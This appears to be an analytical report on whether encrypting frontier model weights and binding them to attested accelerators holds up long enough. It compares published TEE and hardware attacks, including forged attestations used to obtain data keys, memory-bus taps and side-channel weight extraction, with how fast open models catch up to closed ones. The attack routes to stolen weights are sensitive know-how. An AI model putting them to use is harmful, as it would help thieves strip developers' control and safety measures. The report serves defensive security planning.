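# Does Locking Encrypted Model Weights to Accelerators Buy Enough Time? Attacker Cost and Speed Compared with Model Obsolescence

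## What does locking weights to an accelerator do, and what counts as defeating it?

Hardware-locked weights are the stored numbers of a trained AI model, encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt them. A stolen copy should be useless, because the key goes only to a chip that has proved its identity and what software it is running. In May 2024, OpenAI publicly proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator (a specialised chip, such as a GPU or TPU, for training and running AI models) and allowing only authorised GPUs to decrypt them, The Decoder reported. The field does not expect such a lock to hold forever. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body for the underlying technology, aims only to make reading a running machine "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". That standard is based on the attacker's costs and applies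 only while a program runs. Model weights can stay valuable for months afterwards, so a lock on them has to hold for longer.

### Why a copied file is enough

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a description of the order in which to multiply them. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

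Anyone with enough accelerators can load an unencrypted weight file into freely available serving software and run the model. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a thief could then reuse the model, train it further or sell access to it at negligible marginal cost, having paid nothing for the original training. The thief could also remove the model's safety measures, as elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The developer could no longer monitor the model or cut off anyone's access.

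The thief needs the numbers and also the architecture, which is the layout of the multiplications. Getting the architecture is a small obstacle. Jain and colleagues argue that serving software places weights in memory so regularly that a raw copy of the memory reveals where each layer begins and what shape it has. "Readable weights" here means the numbers together with enough of the layout to run them.

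### How a locked deployment works

Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a disk or crossing a network, but not while the model runs, because the chip has to compute with the decrypted weights. Techniques for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for models of this size. Without further protection, the weights therefore sit unencrypted in the host machine's memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the cloud operator can read them there, as can anyone who has taken over the operator's software.

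The lock decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. The rough outline of a deployment below comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and the chip-level detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of NVIDIA's H100.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. The result, the ciphertext, can sit in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service guards the data key and releases it only under a set policy.
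2. The accelerator starts up and checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware. Each chip carries a unique secret that the manufacturer fused into the silicon. The chip combines this secret with fingerprints of its firmware to derive a signing key.
3. The chip signs a report of its identity and software. This is attestation. A verifier follows the signature up a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's own root certificate, asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has lost its validity, and compares the report's measurements with approved values.
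4. The protected program sends its signed attestation document to the key service, along with a temporary public key. If the document passes, the key service encrypts the data key so that only this program can open it, and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected boundary and loads the model, which starts answering requests. An honest program lets only the outputs leave.

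Step five can happen in two places. In the stricter design, only the accelerator holds the key, and the host machine passes along data it cannot read. In the other, a trusted execution environment on the CPU decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator. NVIDIA's current products follow the second design. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes model keys going into a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The lock is then no stronger than that processor's security. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, and researchers have published several flaws in both Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines.

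The key service ties the weights to the chip by enforcing a policy, and that policy can be changed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account, rewrites the key policy and decrypts the weights without attacking any chip. For models whose theft would be most dangerous, the RAND Corporation's 2024 report on securing weights therefore calls for the key to be generated inside the trusted execution environment and never leave it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a much more literal form of binding, in which chips from the company Taalas have one model's weights burned permanently into their transistors. Such a chip has no key to release, but it can run only that model.

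### What commercial accelerators offer in 2026

NVIDIA has sold this protection longest, starting in 2023 with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. Hopper encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU. But when eight Hopper GPUs work together, the data passing between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's chip-to-chip connection, is unencrypted (Nertney and Mandakolathur, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, 2025). That is a serious gap for frontier models, which do not fit on one chip. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink for groups of up to eight GPUs. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links among them (NVIDIA, *Confidential AI Solutions*). Partners were due to start selling it in the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

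In early 2026 elsiejang1 surveyed the chips that American frontier developers use and found on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's. Two competitors have since announced their own. AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026 and lists attestation, memory encryption and encryption of all links as features of the Helios racks that house it. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the new TPU 8tx as built for "secure and confidential inference" (inference is running a finished model). Both are vendors' claims and carry less weight than an outside test. Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips had no equivalent on-chip memory encryption in the elsiejang1 survey, though Amazon's surrounding Nitro platform isolates customers from one another and can attest software before weights are decrypted. Gaps in one vendor's protection matter because developers mix their hardware. Anthropic runs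 models on Trainium, TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and a thief needs a copy from only one of them.

The most important gap in the NVIDIA chips now in wide use is the memory mounted beside the processor. Hopper and Blackwell control which programs may read this memory but, according to Jain and colleagues, do not encrypt its contents. Gu and colleagues likewise say that code and data must be unencrypted there while the GPU works. These two accounts are a better guide than that of Asad and Grunseid, who write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory too. Asad and Grunseid assume the security guarantee, and they measure the overhead of encryption only on the links and the command channel.

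Access control keeps out hostile software but does little against someone who can attach an instrument to the memory, and NVIDIA does not promise protection against such an attacker. Its white paper covers "basic physical attacks", such as a device spliced into a data bus, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Gu and colleagues count any attack that opens the chip package to probe the memory inside as sophisticated, and they expect it to carry a high risk of destroying the chip. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for withstanding the most capable states, including tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted and memory isolation that the accelerator controls by itself. Blackwell meets neither requirement, since its isolation depends on the CPU. The standard adds that such features take years to develop, so an AI developer cannot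 order them once the need is urgent.

Outsiders can check only part of what remains. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands were encrypted but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was exposed. They could not assess one of the six data paths they identified because NVIDIA keeps its software closed.

Slower performance used to be a good reason to leave the protection off. Jain and colleagues cite a 10–20% latency penalty and say that most inference runs without it. Newer measurements show much smaller losses. On eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured system loses about 1–3% of its throughput in inference and 10–13% in training. Poor configuration can raise the inference loss to 30–40%. NVIDIA's own tests on a later Blackwell model show losses of 1.0–7.5%. Google Cloud already uses Blackwell's protection in a large deployment, hosting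 Apple's Private Cloud Compute, though there it protects the user's data rather than the model.

The higher price for training matters because a lock protects only the copies it encrypts. A developer who trains without protection, or keeps an unencrypted backup, has readable weights elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the more general point that running a model inside a secure enclave is only part of securing it.

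### What counts as defeat

An attacker defeats the lock by obtaining readable weights that run on hardware the attacker controls. Any method counts, including reading a chip's memory, tricking the key service, and bribing its administrator.

Stealing the encrypted weights does not count as defeating the lock. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who "harvest now, decrypt later", storing the encrypted file until they find a way to open it. The theft helps them because they then need only the key. But to open an old file, an attacker who has compromised a chip must also find a machine that still holds the right key, or get the key service to release it. If the developer has destroyed every copy of the key, the attacker can open the file only if the encryption itself fails.

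Using the model where it runs does not count as defeating the lock either. Someone with a stolen account, or with control of a data centre whose chips still hold their keys, may get a lot of work out of the model, but only while the machines keep running and the developer cannot shut them off. NVIDIA's session keys vanish when the protected virtual machine closes or the GPU resets, and restarting the model requires another request to the key service. An intruder in this position cannot carry the model away or retrain it freely. Outputs are a harder case because a rival can train another model to imitate them, which is why Thiergart and colleagues list them as a separate asset. A hardware lock does nothing to prevent this imitation, which can do real damage, but the rival ends up with a different model.

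### Break time, extraction time and class breaks

How long the lock holds depends on two durations. The one-off break time, D, is the time from when an attacker first obtains a chip of a given generation to when they can bypass its lock. The per-model extraction time, E, is how long they then take to obtain one model's readable weights.

Adding the two times together for every model would overstate the protection the lock gives. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker buys a new accelerator in January and needs eighteen months to break it. A model that reaches those chips that same day is safe for eighteen months plus E, but one that reaches them two years later is safe only for E, perhaps a few weeks, because the attacker has already broken the accelerator.

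E depends heavily on what the attacker gets from the break. According to Asad and Grunseid, a B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least six of them. An attacker who can only read memory one chip at a time has to succeed on every chip that holds a different part of the model, while one who obtains the data key needs to succeed only once and have a copy of the ciphertext.

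Breaks also differ in whether they carry over from one chip to the next. A class break, once found, works on every device of the same design. Examples are a flaw in shared firmware and the theft of a signing key high in the vendor's certificate chain, which would let the attacker forge attestations. Almost all the effort then falls in D, and E becomes short for every model on that hardware until someone repairs the flaw. Other breaks must be repeated on every chip. Each NVIDIA chip has its own fused secret, so extracting one chip's secret exposes none of the others, and NVIDIA can revoke that chip's certificate if it learns of the theft. The repeated work belongs in E, as do the chips ruined along the way. However, a single chip may be enough if the key service accepts it before anyone notices the theft.

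The question is whether an attacker can get readable weights before they stop being worth having. If a model appears with a new chip generation, the attacker has to fit both D and E into that time. Only E is left for a model that appears after a lasting class break.

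## How long have comparable hardware protections lasted, and what did breaking them cost?

Any estimate of D has to start from locks that people have already broken. The closest precedent is the protected virtual machine on Intel and AMD server processors, because NVIDIA's current design passes the model's key through such a machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix broke both vendors' versions with less than $1,000 of equipment (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD had released the tested processors only one to two years earlier.

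### Three attacks on server memory

The TEE.fail attack records the encrypted data sent between a server's processor and its memory modules by tapping the wires that connect them. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore learn which ciphertexts stand for which known values, then recognise them while the processor handles a secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe recovering an Intel attestation key this way from a single signing operation, on a machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status. Anyone with that key can sign a report attesting to any software on any computer.

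The attacker has to open the server, fit a device between one memory module and its slot, and control the operating system. Schneier (2025) calls this a "three-minute attack" in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Those minutes are the time needed to repeat the attack, so they count toward E, while the research that came first counts toward D.

Two similar attacks on the older DDR4 memory had appeared about a month earlier. WireTap, from the same two universities, also cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes to produce a signing key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The team used it to join a blockchain's test network with a forged attestation and receive the network's master secret. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module costing less than €50. WireTap only observes memory traffic, whereas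 Battering RAM tampers with memory addresses and, Intel (2025) acknowledges, lets the attacker arbitrarily read and write memory protected by Intel's older SGX technology.

Building a dictionary of ciphertexts works well for short secrets that a processor uses in predictable ways, such as keys. Nobody has shown that it can recover a terabyte of varied numbers, such as model weights. An attacker who gets the data key can decrypt the weights without a dictionary.

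The cost of these attacks has fallen steeply. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, observed the pattern of a protected program's memory accesses and put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues, who built their own setup with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, call that figure vastly overestimated. Equipment costs in research papers often reflect only what one laboratory spent.

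Repairs have not lasted either. In late 2024 the Leuven group published BadRAM, which used $10 of equipment to attack AMD's protection (SecurityWeek). Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, and Battering RAM bypassed them within a year. For TEE.fail, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. Intel's earlier desktop version varied its ciphertexts, but it covered at most 512 megabytes of memory, and servers need up to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

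Some attacks on these processors need no soldering. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. A firmware update cannot restore trust in a chip once an attacker has extracted that secret.

### What TEE.fail did to NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Two applications, one for hosting notebooks and one a front end for a language model, accepted both and then ran with no hardware protection while appearing fully protected. The researchers told SecurityWeek in *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that this works because the protected virtual machine on the CPU is the trust anchor for NVIDIA's scheme.

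TEE.fail broke the attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing, but it did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip, read a GPU's memory, decrypt the links between GPUs or recover the weights of a model running on a GPU. Reports that it "broke" NVIDIA's confidential computing are wrong if they suggest that anyone looked inside the GPU.

The distinction may not matter much to a thief. If a developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel machine paired with any genuine NVIDIA GPU, an attacker with one extracted Intel key could send it forged evidence, receive the data key and decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights. The researchers did not try this on a commercial model, but each step follows from what they showed, so D has already run out for such a service.

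A stricter key service would release keys only to listed chips in known buildings. The attacker would then have to reach one of those machines, which is much harder than buying a server. NVIDIA's newest systems use its own Vera processors, which TEE.fail did not test, instead of Intel's or AMD's.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the technique affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a mitigation, for the same reason.

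Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors have the better case if judged by their own documentation, because they designed for data centres whose operators keep strangers away from the machines. But many customers bought the technology so that they would not have to trust the operator, and a developer who locks weights is often in the same position. A lock that relies on honest data-centre staff protects weights from a remote intruder but gives much less protection against a bribed technician.

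Sakurai's interim remedy keeps the vendors' assumption but adds a check meant to verify it. The organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, and the verifier checks this certificate as well as the usual attestation. On Intel machines the extra check took about five milliseconds. It stops an attacker from passing off a server outside a guarded data centre as one inside it, even with a stolen attestation key. By design, it does not protect against someone with physical access to the guarded machines.

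### Consoles, security chips and smartcards

Games consoles have a longer history and a harsher setting, because owners can attack the machine at home for as long as they like. Microsoft released the first Xbox in November 2001. Within about half a year Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, had read its secret start-up key, which every console shared, from a connection between two chips. Sony's PlayStation 3, on sale from November 2006, lasted over three years before George Hotz announced in January 2010 that he had control of its memory. That December a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had implemented its digital signatures so badly that outsiders could calculate the private signing key.

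The Nintendo Switch's protection lasted thirteen months, from March 2017 to April 2018. The flaw was in the permanent start-up code of its NVIDIA Tegra X1 processor, so neither Nintendo nor NVIDIA could fix the consoles already sold.

Breaking a dedicated security chip usually takes a laboratory. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a small chip that protects a computer's keys. In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky showed at the Black Hat security conference that he could open an Infineon TPM, place a probe on its internal wiring and read secrets as the chip used them. The attack took him about six months to develop. Opening a chip exposed only that chip's secrets. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible but that few people had the skill to carry them out.

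Smartcards have the longest lives on record, though a long life did not always mean the chip was secure. Philips introduced the MIFARE Classic card in 1994, and transport systems and offices came to depend on it. Its cipher stayed secret until December 2007, when Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz described most of it after photographing the chip's layers through an optical microscope. Within months, researchers at Radboud University were cloning cards. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab disclosed a weakness that had been in Infineon's security chips, including those in YubiKey login tokens, for fourteen years. His measuring equipment cost about €11,000.

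| Product and release | Public break | Time on sale | Equipment | Access | Class break? | Fix for units already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, Nov 2001 | First half of 2002 | About 6 months | Home-made tap | Own console | Yes, one shared key | No |
| PlayStation 3, Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 (signing key) | 4 years | Ordinary computer | Own console | Yes | Partial |
| Nintendo Switch, Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 | 13 months | USB cable and wire | Own console | Yes | No |
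| Infineon TPM, mid-2000s | Feb 2010 | Several years | Chip laboratory | Chip in hand | No, one chip at a time | No |
| MIFARE Classic, 1994 | Dec 2007 | 13 years | Microscope, radio reader | Card, later only radio range | Yes | No |
| Infineon security chips, about 2010 | Sept 2024 | 14 years | About €11,000 | Token in hand | Method yes, keys no | Not for YubiKeys |
| Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, Apr 2021 | WireTap, Sept 2025 | 4½ years | Under $1,000 | Open server | Method yes, keys no | No |
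| Same Xeons | Battering RAM, autumn 2025 | 4½ years | Under €50 | Open server | Method yes, keys no | No |
| Intel Xeon, 5th generation, Dec 2023 | TEE.fail, Oct 2025 | 22 months | Under $1,000 | Open server, control of operating system | Method yes, keys no | No |
| AMD EPYC with Zen 5, Oct 2024 | TEE.fail, Oct 2025 | 12 months | Under $1,000 | Open server, control of operating system | Method yes, keys no | No |

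"Method yes, keys no" means that an attack works on every device of a design but extracts the secrets of only one device at a time. An attacker may need only one accepted key to unlock the model weights.

The server rows can overstate how long the protections lasted, because they date a particular attack and some of these processors had been broken earlier. In August 2022 researchers published ÆPIC Leak, a software attack that extracted attestation keys from third-generation Xeons sixteen months after they went on sale, though Intel could patch it. AMD's Milan processors were broken sooner. They came out in March 2021, and by August Robert Buhren and colleagues at TU Berlin had extracted their attestation secrets by disturbing the chip's power supply with cheap parts.

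Equipment cost is a poor predictor of how long these chips' protections lasted. Attackers used modest equipment to break both the chips that lasted thirteen and fourteen years and those that lasted months.

### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria is the international scheme under which accredited laboratories test security products. Its evaluators rate the difficulty of an attack on five main factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it, and equipment. For smartcards, they score each factor twice, once for working out the attack and once for repeating it on another device. These two sets of scores correspond closely to D and E.

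Applied unofficially to TEE.fail, the smartcard scale gives roughly the following.

| Heading | Working it out | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than ten samples: 0 | Fewer than ten samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
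| Total | 13 | 6 |

The sum is 19. A score of 16 to 20 means that a product resists only attackers with "basic" potential, the lowest of four grades. A smartcard needs at least 31 for the highest grade. TEE.fail arguably took several kinds of expert to invent and one expert to repeat, which would raise the sum to 23, still well short of 31.

Two features of the scale limit its use for weights. It gives the same five points for any effort longer than a month, so it does not distinguish a lock that takes two months to break from one that takes two years. Its "access" score also mostly depends on how many samples the attacker uses up, and getting past a data centre's guards adds no points. RAND's feasibility scores, by contrast, measure what each class of attacker could do against a whole organisation.

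High marks are no guarantee either. The Infineon weakness that Roche found had passed through about eighty evaluations at the top level.

### Opening the chip

An attacker who cannot trick the attestation might take the chip apart by stripping it layer by layer, photographing it under an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) estimates that this would take three to six months of expert work and $500,000 to $2 million of equipment for a chip made on a 28-nanometre process. Li cites a 2011 conference paper for the estimate, which is not a record of an actual theft.

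Li puts the price of renting a laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so three to six months of working days would cost about $0.3 million to $1.3 million, with no equipment to buy. The paper's headline cost barrier of "over $50,000" would cover only five to ten days.

The estimate is also for an unusual chip. Li's design, like the Taalas chips, has one model's weights built into its wiring, so a complete image of the wiring contains the whole model. A GPU keeps its weights in memory that loses its contents without power, so photographing an unpowered GPU reveals how it works and perhaps where its fused secret is, but not the weights. To get the weights, the attacker must extract that secret or capture the data while the chip is running.

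A leading-edge accelerator is also much larger and has finer features. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres, and Blackwell has 208 billion across two pieces of silicon. Opening the package also risks destroying the chip. But an attacker doesn't need to map all 208 billion transistors to find the small block that handles keys, and one map of that block would work for every chip of the generation. Li's range is therefore a plausible floor for the cost of mapping an entire accelerator, but a poor guide to the cost of the cheapest route to a key. TEE.fail obtained keys for under $1,000 without attacking the GPU.

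### Reading weights from outside the chip

Chips also leak information through their power use and radio emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers being processed. An attacker who records enough of these variations can sometimes work out the numbers. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used this method to recover neural network parameters from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. On the older board, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network after ten days of recording and one or two days of preparing the data. On the newer board, they recovered 316 parameters from a single layer. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

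Each weight on the older board took six minutes of computing once the recordings were ready. At that rate, a million weights would take more than eleven years on one machine, and a trillion would take about eleven million years. The work splits easily among many machines, and the BarraCUDA paper judges that a well-funded company or state could extract its whole target network, which has a few million parameters. Data-centre GPUs also have many more processing units, and the attacker might need a separate probe for each.

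*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the frontier case by extracting parameters from Tensor Cores, the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in large language models. The researchers got more information from their recordings by combining many calculations that use the same weight. Their target was still a two-layer network on a Jetson board. They also picked up emissions from a desktop GPU running a language model, from a metre away and through glass, but this part is exploratory. Their most practical point is that if a company has adapted a public model by adding a small set of extra weights, a thief needs only those extra weights.

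*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that attackers are a long way from copying a full frontier model. The paper shares several authors with BarraCUDA and Kraken, so there is no obvious reason to suspect bias against the method. It simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements and counted how many recordings the attacker needed to copy a network well enough to match its accuracy. An eight-layer network needed 5,000 and an eleven-layer one 20,000. For a 21-layer network, even 200,000 were too few. Errors and a shrinking variety of data make each further layer harder to copy, and the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with depth.

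If the trend between the first two results holds, the number of recordings needed quadruples with every three layers. At that rate, GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 96 layers, would require more than 10²¹ recordings. Two results from different designs are a poor basis for a forecast, and the real number could differ enormously, but no plausible correction would bring it within reach of the same technique.

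Noise makes the weights harder to recover. When Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulation to the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements and gave it 12 million recordings of a trained network, it recovered 34% of the first layer's bits and under 2% of the second's. BarraCUDA had done better partly because its networks had random weights rather than trained ones, and because its analysis worked out each new weight using the true values of earlier weights, which a real thief would not have.

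This is good evidence against the present method but weaker evidence against the whole approach. Qaiss and colleagues say that new techniques might succeed and that networks using integers, which they did not test, may be easier to attack. Partial success would also help a thief somewhat, because recovering the early layers reduces the data needed to retrain the rest.

In the same noise-free simulation, an attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key from the standard AES cipher, though a real, well-shielded chip would require far more. Encryption protects a very long list of weights with a short key, and these methods were invented to steal such keys, so a thief with a probe and a copy of the encrypted weights should target the key.

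### Secret breaks and untested locks

The intervals in the table run from a product's release to a public break. They are a poor measure of D because they leave out unannounced breaks and include years when no serious attacker was trying.

The first omission makes locks look stronger than they are, because academics benefit from publishing their attacks, while spy agencies and criminal groups benefit from keeping theirs secret. Anyone could have found the Infineon weakness during its fourteen years, and there is no way to know whether someone did. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but that is only weak evidence that no one has, since a forged attestation is meant to look like a real one.

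There is better evidence that some locks lasted because few people tried to break them. The PlayStation 3 is the standard example. Sony at first let owners install Linux on it, which gave skilled hobbyists what they wanted, but withdrew the feature in April 2010. Fail0verflow argued that the console had stayed unbroken for so long because these hobbyists had no reason to attack it, and attackers recovered the signing key within nine months of the change. MIFARE Classic also fits the pattern, since it stayed secure for thirteen years and was then broken within months of the first close examination. The three attacks on server memory fit too, because they appeared within about a month of one another after years in which the hardware they exploited had hardly changed.

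But neglect does not explain every long-lived protection. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and kept its games protected for more than ten years, despite a large market for pirated copies. Microsoft had designed the console from the start to resist attacks by its owner. A table of broken protections also leaves out those that still hold, so it makes protections look shorter-lived than they are.

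No publicly known attack has read the weights inside one of NVIDIA's protected GPUs, but that absence is hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues describe the protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The chips are also expensive, and outsiders have had access to ones with this protection only since 2023. Given these obstacles, there would be no public break even if the protection were weak. The obstacles would hinder a state much less, because it can buy the chips and hire specialists, and AI-assisted research may further reduce the labour needed. A state could also keep a successful break secret.

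Tarnovsky's six months is the most useful single figure for D because it measures how long one skilled person worked on the attack and excludes the wait for somebody to begin. A frontier accelerator is a harder target than a 2010 security chip, and a frontier model is worth far more than anything that chip protected. An attacker with physical access would need to invent little beyond the published attacks to break the CPU half of today's locks. Developers have no measured D for the GPU half, and the two or three years it has gone without a public break are not a substitute for one.

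## How long does a frontier model stay ahead of what anyone can download?

A lock that takes a year to break may be good enough for a model that is out of date in six months. A model can count as out of date when a rival releases something better, when an equally good model becomes free to download, or when the developer withdraws it from sale. By these measures, recent models last from a few weeks to two years. The arrival of an equally good free model matters most here, because few people would bother to steal a model when they could download its equal, though an ageing model keeps some special uses.

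### Time in first place

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ranks models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because models eventually answer nearly every question correctly and the test no longer separates them. Epoch therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

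score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − b)))

Here c is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With invented values of 150 for b and 0.2 for k, a model with a capability of 140 scores about 12% and one at 160 scores about 88%. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties from the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks.

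The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI scaled them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits the curves. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which allows a rough conversion of points into months.

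GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI found that seventeen models led between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some real leads were longer.

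The seven-week figure for time in first place reflects competition among closed developers. The models that took over first place were also closed, so a thief who had stolen last month's leader still held a model that nobody could download. Losing first place makes stolen weights obsolete only for someone who needs the very best model.

### The open-weight lag in general ability

The open-weight lag is the time until a freely downloadable model matches a given closed one. Epoch AI has estimated it twice with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 Epoch drew one line for the best closed models since January 2023 and another for the best open ones. The lines were 3.5 months apart on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but in the summer of 2024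 the gap temporarily closed when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis covered January to May of that year. For each day, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index to each sample. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag on this test was four months. The rise from the earlier figure is too small to show a trend, given the width of the earlier interval.

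The 5% rule favors open models, because a model can pass even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. By this stricter rule, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was five months behind when it was released in April 2026. Its score of 151.6 beat every closed model released before Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025.

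The size of the gap in points also suggests a longer lag. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points at its rate of 14 a year. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the time to real parity than the headline figure of four months.

Other comparisons give similar figures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, on a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That comparison includes Chinese models that nobody can download.

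In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking fast. They divide the history of language models into three eras, score each era's models on a separate set of four benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview in September 2024. In the era of agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

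That is a weak basis for a forecast, because it covers only three eras and the result depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the same benchmarks, but open models took six months to pass it. Epoch's estimates show no halving either. The evidence supports a lag of several months in 2026 much better than it supports any particular rate of decline.

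Most of these studies also measure the lag backward, from an open model to the closed model it matches. A developer choosing a lock needs the forward lag, from a new closed model to the day an open one will match it. The two lags are the same while progress is steady, but they differ after a jump. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 already had 60, and the 3.4-month figure does not indicate when an open model would reach that score.

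Since Epoch's May estimate, closed models have improved faster. The top ECI score rose from 159 in late April 2026, held by GPT-5.5 Pro, to 174 by November, a record set by Claude Fable 5.2 and reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 15 points in about half a year, roughly twice the earlier pace. Open models would have to speed up by as much to stay the same number of months behind.

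### The lag in cyber skills

Frontier models can have a longer lead in one dangerous skill than a general index shows, and hacking is the best-measured case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run its own comparisons since 2023. In July 2026 it estimated that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

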